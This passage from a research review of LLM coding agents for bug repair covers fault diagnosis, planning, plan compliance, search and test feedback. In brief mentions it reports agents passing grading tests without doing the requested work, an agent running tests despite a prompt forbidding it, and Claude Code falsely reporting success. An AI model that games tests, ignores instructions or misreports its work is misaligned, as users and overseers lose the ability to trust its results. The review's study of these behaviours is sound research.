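1. **Trace the tests.** FORECAST inserts reporting code into the program and runs the failing tests, along with passing tests that share code with them. The traces record which branches and conditions held, how values compared, where the program set and used each variable, and which functions it called.
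2. **Compare the runs call by call.** It merges the traces into one tree of calls. Each point in the tree stands for a function reached by a particular sequence of calls, and holds what the passing and failing runs did just before entering the function and before leaving it.
3. **Keep what separates them.** At each point that both kinds of run reach, FORECAST scores every recorded fact, and its opposite, by how well it separates failing from passing observations. It also tries pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". A call that only failing runs make counts as a difference too.
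4. **Shorten and order the list.** It drops facts that score below 0.6, unless nothing scores higher, removes duplicates and keeps at most ten. These stay in the order in which the program executed them.
5. **Append the result.** The list goes at the end of the issue as plain text, with a file, line and score for each item, so any agent that builds its prompts from the issue will include it.

The score in step 3 is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

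(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of failing observations in which the fact does and does not hold, and FP and TN are the same counts for passing observations. In the `middle` example, "line 6 ran" scores 0.71 because it holds in both failing tests and one passing test. "`y` is smaller than `x`" scores 0.5 because it holds in both failing tests and two passing tests. The two facts joined by "and" score 1, and this combination describes the bug.

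Smytzek and colleagues call the list a cause chain, but they don't claim to have shown that each item causes the next. To show that, FORECAST would have to change the program's state and check whether the failure disappears. The list may also omit the faulty line. In their example, a calculator program adds when it should subtract. The test 1 − 0 runs the faulty line but still passes, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result. The diagnosis doesn't include that line, but it does include the fact that a failing run called the subtraction code from the multiplication code, which no passing run did.

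### What the diagnosis was worth

The main experiment used all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and five agents of different designs, from the fixed pipeline Agentless to the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. Each agent attempted every issue with and without the diagnosis, using both Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, and Qwen3.5 27B, an open one, for a total of 6,000 attempts.

| Agent | Haiku 4.5, without | Haiku 4.5, with | Qwen3.5, without | Qwen3.5, with |
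|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| All five | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

The diagnosis improved every agent with both models, and Qwen3.5 with the diagnosis beat Haiku 4.5 without it. These gains are unlikely to be luck, since the smallest was 23 issues and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by at most seven.

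To find out what the agents were using, the researchers replaced the diagnosis with other text and reran two of the agents with Qwen3.5. The first two rows below are averages over three runs.

| Added to the issue | mini-SWE-agent (of 300) | RepairAgent (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| The diagnosis | 198 | 173 |
| The diagnosis of another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| The same causes, shuffled | 150 | 96 |
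| Only the locations of the causes | 125 | 66 |
| Ten most suspicious methods by statistical localisation | 126 | not tested |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| The diagnosis plus the failing tests and their output | 234 | not tested |

Giving the agent a diagnosis from a different issue produced no gain and no detectable harm, so the gain did not come from a longer or more official-looking prompt. Shuffling the causes removed about 60% of the gain. The shuffled version also dropped the words "leads to" between causes, but replacing those words with "then" in the correct order made almost no difference, so the order itself must matter. Giving the agent only the locations kept about a tenth of the gain, which is strong evidence that these agents lacked an explanation more than a place to look. The diagnosis also helped when none of its listed causes was in a file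 that the developers changed. On those issues, the resolve rate with Haiku 4.5 rose by 20.7 points, compared with 23.7 points on the rest.

A diagnosis took a median of 40 minutes of machine time, mostly to build the tree of calls. The median was 108 minutes for Matplotlib, a plotting library, and the slowest single diagnosis took almost 11 hours. With Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis reduced the model cost per resolved issue from $0.85 to $0.49. Several attempts at the same bug can share one diagnosis, but for a single attempt the diagnosis usually takes longer than the repair.

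### The tests behind the diagnosis

FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the bug, and in this experiment it used the benchmark's hidden tests. SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and Agentless don't have access to those tests, so FORECAST's diagnosis gave them information that an agent doesn't normally have.

mini-SWE-agent resolved 118 issues at baseline, 150 in a control where it saw the failing tests and their output, and 198 with the diagnosis. The gap of 48 issues between the last two is a better estimate of what the explanation adds than the full gain of 80. RepairAgent, which could run the hidden tests with or without the diagnosis, gained the most. Its 89.3% is not comparable with ordinary SWE-bench scores because it could check its patches against the tests that would grade them.

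The experiment therefore shows how much a good diagnosis helps when a reliable reproducing test is available, which is often not the case. *SBEST* (2024) found a test that triggered the fault for only two of 60 bugs with crash reports. An agent can write its own test, but such tests are often wrong, as Agentless's were. A diagnosis based on a faulty test would explain the wrong failure, and could mislead more than one from an unrelated issue because it would concern the right part of the program. Smytzek and colleagues did not test this case. They also ran both models with extended reasoning switched off, and a stronger model that works out more of the failure itself might gain less from a diagnosis.

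### What the project's history adds

In Git, the version-control system that most projects use, the command `git blame` shows which commit (a saved set of changes) last modified each line. The last change to a faulty line is often the one that introduced the bug, so it may show what the code did before. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on mini-SWE-agent, that receives this history in its prompt. The paper tests three forms of the history: the names of all functions in the files that the commit changed, the faulty function before and after the commit, and the commit's line-by-line changes.

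For one bug in pandas, a Python data library, the history contained the fix. An earlier version of a correlation function set an option to true when the caller supplied no second dataset, and a later commit lost that default. The agent saw the old version and restored the default. Such cases were rare. More often, the history led the agent to the right function, and the agent wrote its own fix. For 29% of the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J, the fix only adds code, so there is no faulty line to look up. For these bugs, the system used the history of a nearby line.

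Shi and colleagues first gave the agent the exact lines the developers had changed. The best form of history raised the number of Defects4J bugs with a plausible patch from 522 to 545 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest of three models, but chance could explain this difference. The weaker models gained far more, with Devstral-Small-2 rising from 218 to 330 and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 129 to 212.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the agent had to rely on Ochiai's ten highest-ranked lines. Only about 30% of bugs had a line that the developers changed among those ten, so `git blame` often retrieved an irrelevant commit. Across three models and two benchmarks, the best single form of history gave a significant gain in one of six comparisons. That gain was for Qwen3-Coder-Next on Defects4J (from 87 to 145 of 827 bugs). On the Python bugs, the same model did slightly better without history.

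The paper's more favourable figure combines the three forms. With DeepSeek and Ochiai's ranking, at least one of them repaired 679 of the 827 bugs, against 466 without history. But that compares three attempts with one. Shi and colleagues argue that the extra repairs must come from the history, because they set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Even at that setting, any change to a prompt can change the steps an agent takes, and they acknowledge that the setting does not guarantee identical runs. The agent without history would also need three attempts, perhaps with small changes to its prompt, before the difference could count as evidence for history.

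## Giving the agent a plan and seeing whether it follows it

An agent that knows where the fault lies still has to decide the order of its work. Researchers use "planning" for four ways of helping with this. A workflow in the prompt lists the phases of the job, so that the model doesn't edit code it hasn't understood or submit a patch it hasn't tested. A task list the model keeps up to date should stop it losing its place in a long run. A plan computed from the code's dependencies should stop it changing one function and forgetting the others that rely on it. Search over alternative trajectories lets it go back and try another when the current one fails.

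### Workflows and task lists

According to *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the prompts for SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and several other agents give much the same workflow: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. These harnesses have no state machine like RepairAgent's to enforce the workflow, so a model can skip a phase.

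*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a typical task list. On the first turn, the harness prompts the model for a plan, which the model saves with the `update_plan` tool. On each later turn, the harness adds the current list to the model's input but not to the stored conversation, so old versions don't accumulate. The list helped the weaker models in the study solve more tasks and mainly reduced the cost of running the stronger ones.

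Some products have the developer review the plan, which gives them a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it becomes code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose user can approve a plan or send it back with changes. The harness then turns the approved plan into a task list. According to *Waypoint* (2026), GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro produce a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each document before the tool writes the next. Whether the plan files that teams save alongside their code improve the results is still an open question, according to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026).

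### CodePlan, a plan from the code's dependencies

Some jobs consist of one change that forces many others, such as moving a project to a new version of a library. *CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a library function, `create_complex`, that used to return a pair of numbers and now returns an object. The project's function `func` calls it and has to change. `func` then returns an object too, which breaks `process`, a function in another file that expects a pair.

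CodePlan analyses the project to find relations between pieces of code, such as function calls and class inheritance. Its plan is a graph in which each node holds a piece of code, an edit instruction and a status, pending or completed. The user supplies the starting edits. For each pending node, CodePlan gives the model the node's code, related code and the earlier edits that made this one necessary. It merges the model's answer into the project, classifies the change, and adds nodes for whatever the change may affect. If a function's inputs or return type change, its callers and the methods that override it may need editing. If only the body changes, the callers may need editing only when the change alters an object that they can also reach. Once no nodes are pending, CodePlan runs a check such as a build and turns any errors into the starting edits for another round.

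A simpler system could use build errors to choose what to edit next. Bairi and colleagues point out that some changes cause no build error, such as returning false where a function used to return true. Build errors can also mislead the model. If the requested edit changes a method that overrides one in a parent class, the compiler reports that the edited method no longer matches the parent's, and a model that fixes the error there will undo the requested edit.

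With GPT-4, CodePlan got five of six projects to pass the checks, while versions guided only by build or type errors got none to pass. The largest job changed 97 files, with 63 starting edits and 375 that followed from them. Six projects is a small sample, but the mechanism suits this kind of work well. It is less useful for an ordinary bug report, where nobody yet knows the first edit.

### SWE-Search, a search over trajectories

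Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, wanted agents to be able to abandon a bad line of work. Their system saves each state of the run in a tree, with actions as the branches, so the agent can return to an earlier state and act differently. To decide where to continue, it gives every action *a* in state *s* a score and picks the highest:

score(*s*, *a*) = V(*s*, *a*) + C · √(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *a*)) + α · e^(−β(*d*−1)) − γ · √*d*

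V is the estimated value of the action. N(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has taken that action from it, so the second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. The last two terms depend on the depth *d* in the tree. One is a bonus that shrinks with depth and encourages trying different approaches early, and the other is a penalty that grows with depth. The designer sets the constants C, α, β and γ.

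Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. It has taken one action eight times, with a value of 0.7, and another twice, with a value of 0.5. Without the depth terms, which are equal here, the scores are 0.7 + 0.54 = 1.24 and 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57. The search therefore picks the second action, which has a lower value but has been tried less often.

A second model call, the value agent, supplies V and a written explanation. The main agent sees the explanation if it returns to the parent state. In one SymPy issue, the main agent edited the code, ran tests that passed, and stopped. The value agent gave the result a low score because the tests might have missed some cases. The main agent went back, wrote new tests that failed, and fixed the bug.

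On SWE-bench Lite, search raised the resolve rate of all five models by four to seven percentage points, for example from 25.7% to 31.0% with GPT-4o. The paper reports an average relative gain of 23%, but it divides each gain by the new score. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives an average of about 30%. SWE-Search allowed up to 100 search steps and up to three branches from each state, while the baseline agent followed a single path, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from choosing well among them. When the search had produced a correct patch, selecting by value score found it 73% of the time, and using a debate between model calls found it 84% of the time.

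### Measuring whether an agent follows its plan

Liu and colleagues tested what the workflow in the prompt contributes by running SWE-agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under eight plan settings. They used four models: GPT-5 mini, the coding model Devstral-small, and the open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The paper reports 21,120 trajectories in its conclusion but 16,991 in its abstract. Repeat runs with the standard plan would account for most of the difference.

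The researchers labelled each action with its phase and calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Phase coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- **Phase order** takes the step at which each phase first occurs, finds the longest set of these that is in the planned order, and divides its length by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by that number plus the number of kinds of out-of-plan phase that occur.

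Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three measures, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had read the code. In the planned order, the phases first occurred at steps 5 (navigation), 1 (reproduction), 8 (patching) and 10 (validation). The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1, and if no out-of-plan phase occurs, fidelity is also 1 and compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. If the agent had also run the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't include, fidelity would be 4/5 and compliance about 0.84.

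An agent that only navigates and patches scores 2/4 on both coverage and order, for a total of 0.63, so a skipped phase is penalized twice. The measures also don't account for the quality of the work, so a useless reproduction test scores the same as a good one.

### What happened when the plan changed

With the standard plan, SWE-agent resolved 64.8% of the issues with Devstral-small, 56.3% with GPT-5 mini, 39.4% with DeepSeek-R1 and 38.4% with DeepSeek-V3. The table gives average compliance with whichever plan the agent received, first for resolved issues, then for unresolved ones.

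| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 |
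| Summary of changes added at the end | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Every model resolved fewer issues without a plan. The loss was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly kept to a similar workflow. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, particularly R1, which tended to go straight from navigating to patching. Each model also resolved some issues without a plan that it had missed with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was chance, since the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 when Liu and colleagues counted only issues with the same outcome in three runs of the standard plan. In the remaining cases,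 the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test.

Removing the reproduction phase from the plan lowered the success of all four models. Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it uses that phase to catch wrong patches, but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which often skips validation on its own.

Adding an initial phase for running existing tests made little difference to the success of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which often run them without being told to. DeepSeek-V3 did clearly worse with this phase. The long test output seems to have led it to repair the test environment instead of finding the bug. Asking for a summary at the end had almost no effect, except on DeepSeek-R1.

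When the reordered plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. Its success fell moderately, as did GPT-5 mini's. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more readily and resolved 196 issues, up from 191. On the issues with stable outcomes, however, its rate didn't improve, going from 38.3% to 38%.

Liu and colleagues report that reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success. Their compliance figures only weakly support the claim about violations. GPT-5 mini's compliance did not change, Devstral-small's and DeepSeek-V3's rose by at most 0.02, and DeepSeek-R1's fell. If reminders do help, they probably do so in a way these measures don't capture, such as keeping the model on the task.

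Differences of a few issues mean little in this study. Over three identical runs with the standard plan, the outcome varied for 99 of the 500 issues with GPT-5 mini and for 213 with DeepSeek-R1.

Liu and colleagues ran the same settings on 31 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro that at least one of the models could resolve with the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average than on Verified. The DeepSeek models in particular alternated between navigating and patching without reaching validation. The Pro tasks are harder and less likely to be in the training data, so the plan may be too general for difficult work, or some of the compliance on Verified may have come from the models' familiarity with its issues.

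### Why an incomplete plan can do worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are the most dramatic, but they are poor evidence for this conclusion. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, and many of these ended early. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the plan merely asked for a closing summary, which can hardly have misled R1 about how to fix a bug. R1 seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in the prompt.

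Better evidence comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which both reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan at all. Without a plan, a model falls back on habits from its training, which for these two include writing a reproduction test. The three-phase plan partly overrides that habit, presumably because the model treats the list as complete. A workflow for a capable model should therefore include every important phase or leave the order to the model.

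The small loss from removing the whole plan doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore it, because the plan may match what they would do anyway. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) showed this in *The Default Trap* with customer-service agents that had to choose which of two records to read first. One model picked record A in 91% of cases when its plan put A first, in 85% with no plan, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. The first two figures alone make the plan look almost irrelevant, but the third shows that the model followed it closely. The standard workflow is similarly close to what GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small do without a plan. In the full tasks in *The Default Trap*, plans didn't always improve results despite their strong influence over single choices, and changed success by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan.

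A plan could also come from the agent's own experience with the bug. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent attempts the repair, condenses that attempt into a short plan, and starts again with the plan in its prompt. This raised resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified with several models, though a second attempt alone might account for some of the gain.

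### Whether following the plan causes success

Liu and colleagues changed the text of the plan and kept the model, harness and issues the same, so their experiments show that the text affects success. The experiments don't show that following the plan more closely improves success. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small did, but its success rate fell far more when it had no plan, so a plan can help a model that follows it only loosely.

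Within a setting, compliance is only weakly linked to success. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in resolved runs than in unresolved ones, but Devstral-small's scores were only slightly apart, at 0.92 and 0.90. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in unresolved runs.

Issue difficulty can produce such patterns in both directions. GPT-5 mini often skips reproduction when an issue looks easy and follows the plan more closely when it looks hard, so higher compliance is associated with failure. Other runs may get stuck on a hard issue and never reach validation, in which case the failure causes the low compliance. Comparing issues of similar difficulty helps somewhat. On the hard ones, GPT-5 mini's compliance was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.88 and 0.64. These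 gaps could mean that the phases matter most on hard issues or that failing runs break off early. Liu and colleagues sensibly advise using compliance as a warning sign during a run and not as something to maximise.

A stronger test is to make the harness enforce the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had each model write its own plan for each SWE-bench Verified issue. When they put the plan in the prompt without enforcing it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the steps in the declared order in 25% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and Gemma-4-26B in 12%. These figures are rough because, in a check on a different benchmark, the software that matched steps to actions agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

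In other runs, the harness controlled execution. It carried out the steps of a fixed plan as written. For a hierarchical plan, a coordinating model call divided the job into subgoals and passed them to workers.

| Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced | Hierarchical plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% |
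| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% |

Enforcing a fixed plan helped the two weaker models a great deal but did not help DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the three. The hierarchical plan helped all three, but it changes both how closely the agent follows the plan and how the work is done, by splitting it among separate model calls. Oota and colleagues also tested a search method in which the agent carries out several plans and a judge picks the best result. It did worse than the hierarchical plan with every model on these issues, despite having a larger budget.

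## Using tests as feedback while the agent works

Tests can help an agent reproduce a bug, revise a patch after a failure, or choose among candidate patches, as in Agentless. How useful they are depends on where they come from. A project's existing tests can show that a patch has broken something, but they rarely cover the reported bug, because a test that covered it would already have been failing. An agent therefore usually writes its own test for the bug, but if it misunderstands the bug, the test and the patch may both be wrong in the same way. *TDFlow* (2025) avoids this problem by giving agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. However, agents that are given the grading tests may pass them without doing what the user asked, a problem that *Building to the Test* (2026) examines.

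### Self-Debugging and Reflexion

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) described an early feedback loop called Self-Debugging. The model writes a program, explains it in words, and receives feedback on whether it is correct, which can include test results. It then tries again, up to ten times, though most successful runs ended within three rounds.

The paper compared versions of its method with and without test execution. One task was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each function. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.4% when it received test results and explained its code, but only to 78.4% at best when it had to judge the code without running it. On MBPP's Python exercises, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with execution and to 76.4% without. Running the program therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain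 on translation and about half of it on MBPP. In the translation task, the model had all ten tests that decided its score, so any program that passed them counted as correct, but an agent fixing a new bug has no such tests.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its own tests. The harness keeps up to six that are valid code and runs the program against them. If the program fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The loop ends early once all the tests pass.

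Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests, which the model wrote itself. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. Failures were even less reliable, since 40% of the programs that failed on HumanEval and 59% of those that failed on MBPP were correct. A failure on MBPP was more likely to mean a bad test than a bad program. The researchers still considered it a lesser problem for correct programs to fail than for wrong ones to pass, because the model can recognise a bad test and keep its program, whereas a wrong program that passes ends the run.

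Reflexion also tests versions of its system with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. The gain and the loss are only four problems each, but it is plausible that the model needs both some evidence that its program is wrong and some idea of why.

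### Whether to repair a program or start again

Each round of repair uses model calls that could have produced a new program instead. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two at equal cost, using a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of *k* independently generated programs passes all the tests. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Researchers generate *n* programs for a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* programs that pass, and calculate

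pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked from the *n* all fail. If three of ten programs pass, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, and on average it underestimates the true value. Researchers then average the result over all problems. *CodeGen* (2022), for instance, used 200 programs per problem for values of *k* up to 100.

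Olausson and colleagues counted each repaired program as another sample, so they compared ten initial programs with one repair each against 20 fresh programs (pass@20). On 300 programming challenges from the APPS dataset, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with the repairs as with the fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did only 0.97 times as well as with 22 fresh ones. Starting with many different programs worked better than repeatedly repairing a few, presumably because a larger set was more likely to include one that was nearly right.

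The quality of the explanation limited how well repair worked. The researchers asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. When GPT-4 used their explanations instead of its own, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. FORECAST's results with much newer models also suggest that a good explanation makes repair more effective.

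*Effective Large Language Model Debugging with Best-first Tree Search* (Song, Raiman and Catanzaro, 2024) reported that repair with self-reflection kept its advantage after accounting for the computation used by the extra model calls. The system used a tree search to decide which program to work on next, so the value of repair probably depends on how a system divides its attempts. Either result is also hard to apply to repository work, because a fresh attempt at a short puzzle takes little computation, while an agent that starts again on a large code base may have to find the fault a second time.

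### What passing a test proves

A high pass@k means a correct program is probably among the candidates, but the system still has to identify it, and the only evidence may be an imperfect test.

As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 200 patches, half of them correct. Its test rejects 5% of the correct patches and accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Pass the test | Fail the test | Total |
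|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong patches | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All patches | 125 | 75 | 200 |

Of the 125 patches that pass, 95 are correct, or 76%. The general formula is

P(correct | pass) = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

where *p* is the share of patches that are correct before testing, *a* is the share of correct patches that the test rejects, and *b* is the share of wrong patches that it accepts.

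The result depends heavily on *p*. If 80% of the patches are correct before testing, 93% of those that pass are correct. If only 10% are correct before testing, the figure is 26%. Passing the same test is therefore much weaker evidence for a bug that the agent usually gets wrong. Halving *b* to 15% raises the original 76% to 86%, while reducing *a* to zero raises it only to 77%. Catching more wrong patches therefore does much more to make a pass convincing than rejecting fewer good ones.

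A second test with the same error rates raises the figure to 91%, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests are based on the same misreading of the issue, the second may add nothing. A system can also produce a correct patch and fail to choose it. With ten independent patches, each with a 50% chance of being correct, pass@10 is 99.9%. But if the system picks at random among the patches that pass the test, the formula gives only a 76% chance that its choice is correct.

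Reflexion's published rates already reflect the starting share. Its 16.3% for MBPP is the share of passing programs that were wrong, so it is comparable to the 24% in this illustration, not the 30%.

### Forbidding, rationing and allowing test runs

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much running code helps an agent that can already read and edit it. They first examined 7,745 public trajectories from the SWE-bench rankings, covering four agents and 12 models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. Averages ranged from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands, another open-source agent, with Claude 4 Sonnet. Runs late in a trajectory passed more often than early ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents' understanding improved, but it could also be because tests that reproduce a bug are supposed to fail until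 the bug is fixed.

They then ran 3,000 repair attempts on 200 tasks, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from Verified. They used three agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions:

- **Forbidden.** The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were not installed. The agent could still read the code and the existing tests.
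- **One point** and **three points.** The agent had a budget in which a test run cost one point and a Python script 0.3. It kept its own count, and nothing stopped it from overspending.
- **Cost reminder.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to consider the cost.
- **Free.** The prompt set no limits.

The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved, which is also the number resolved, since each row covers 100 tasks.

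| Agent and task set | Forbidden | One point | Three points | Cost reminder | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, free execution beat no execution by an average of 1.25 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts had the same outcome with and without execution. Only the attempt with free execution succeeded in 29 pairs, and only the attempt without execution succeeded in the other 24.

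Forbidding execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and its average time per task from 17–21 minutes to 9–10 minutes. Much of the extra token use when execution was allowed came from test output that piled up in the context window. Codex saved only 14% of its tokens on Lite and 1% on Verified. OpenCode did best when execution was allowed at only one point. With free execution, test output crowded its small context window, and it often finished without producing a patch.

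Despite the ban on running tests, Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and about half of these returned a pass or fail result. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified tasks with test commands blocked. Claude Code resolved 63, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

### Why execution changed so few outcomes

Lin and colleagues looked separately at test runs before and after the first edit. In tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files 97–98% of the time under either condition. Only 49% of its reproduction runs in these tasks gave useful information about where the fault was. This is good evidence that agents can find the right file by reading, but a reproduction test may also help an agent understand the failure, which this measure doesn't capture. Localisation is also least likely to have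 been a problem in tasks solved under both conditions.

Tests run after the first edit often failed to expose a wrong patch. Among failed tasks where the agent had tested its patch, its own checks passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These percentages are uncertain because the paper reports 84 such tasks for Claude Code in one place and 58 in another. Passing "at least once" is also a loose standard, since the successful run could have tested something unrelated to the bug.

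These percentages cover only the wrong patches that the agents submitted, usually after a chance to correct whatever their tests had caught, so they are not the same as *b* in the formula above. They exclude cases where a test exposed a bad patch and led to a good one. The percentages still show that a passing check is weak evidence once an agent has decided to submit. If *b* were 81% and the other values stayed as in the illustration, a pass would raise the chance that a patch is correct from 50% to only 54%.

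### How far the result extends

With 100 tasks in each group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of a few points, so it does not prove that execution is useless, even on these tasks. Only Codex's results on Verified met the study's formal standard for showing that the two conditions were within five points. On Verified, Claude Code did three to five points better with execution in every version of the comparison.

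Contamination is harder to rule out because the tasks come from public Python projects, and a model that remembers a fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues point out that the patches written with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could remember what a fix does and write it differently each time. They also note that the training data for OpenCode's model ends before the release of Verified. However, Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which was already public in 2023, and OpenCode solved too few tasks to provide much evidence either way.

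The models and tasks are also old. Both commercial models date from 2025. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the resolve rate on Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, so these tasks are no longer difficult for the best agents. Tests should help more when the first patch is usually wrong, provided they can detect the mistake. To check this, Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified tasks by how many separate places the developers had changed. Claude Code did better without execution on the most complex group, but that group had only 13 tasks.

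For routine bugs, the savings from running fewer tests are a good reason not to let an agent run them after every small edit, but a much weaker reason to skip the final check. That check is needed because Claude Code has falsely reported success. To save tokens, the harness can return its output to the model only if something fails.

### Whether agents should write new tests

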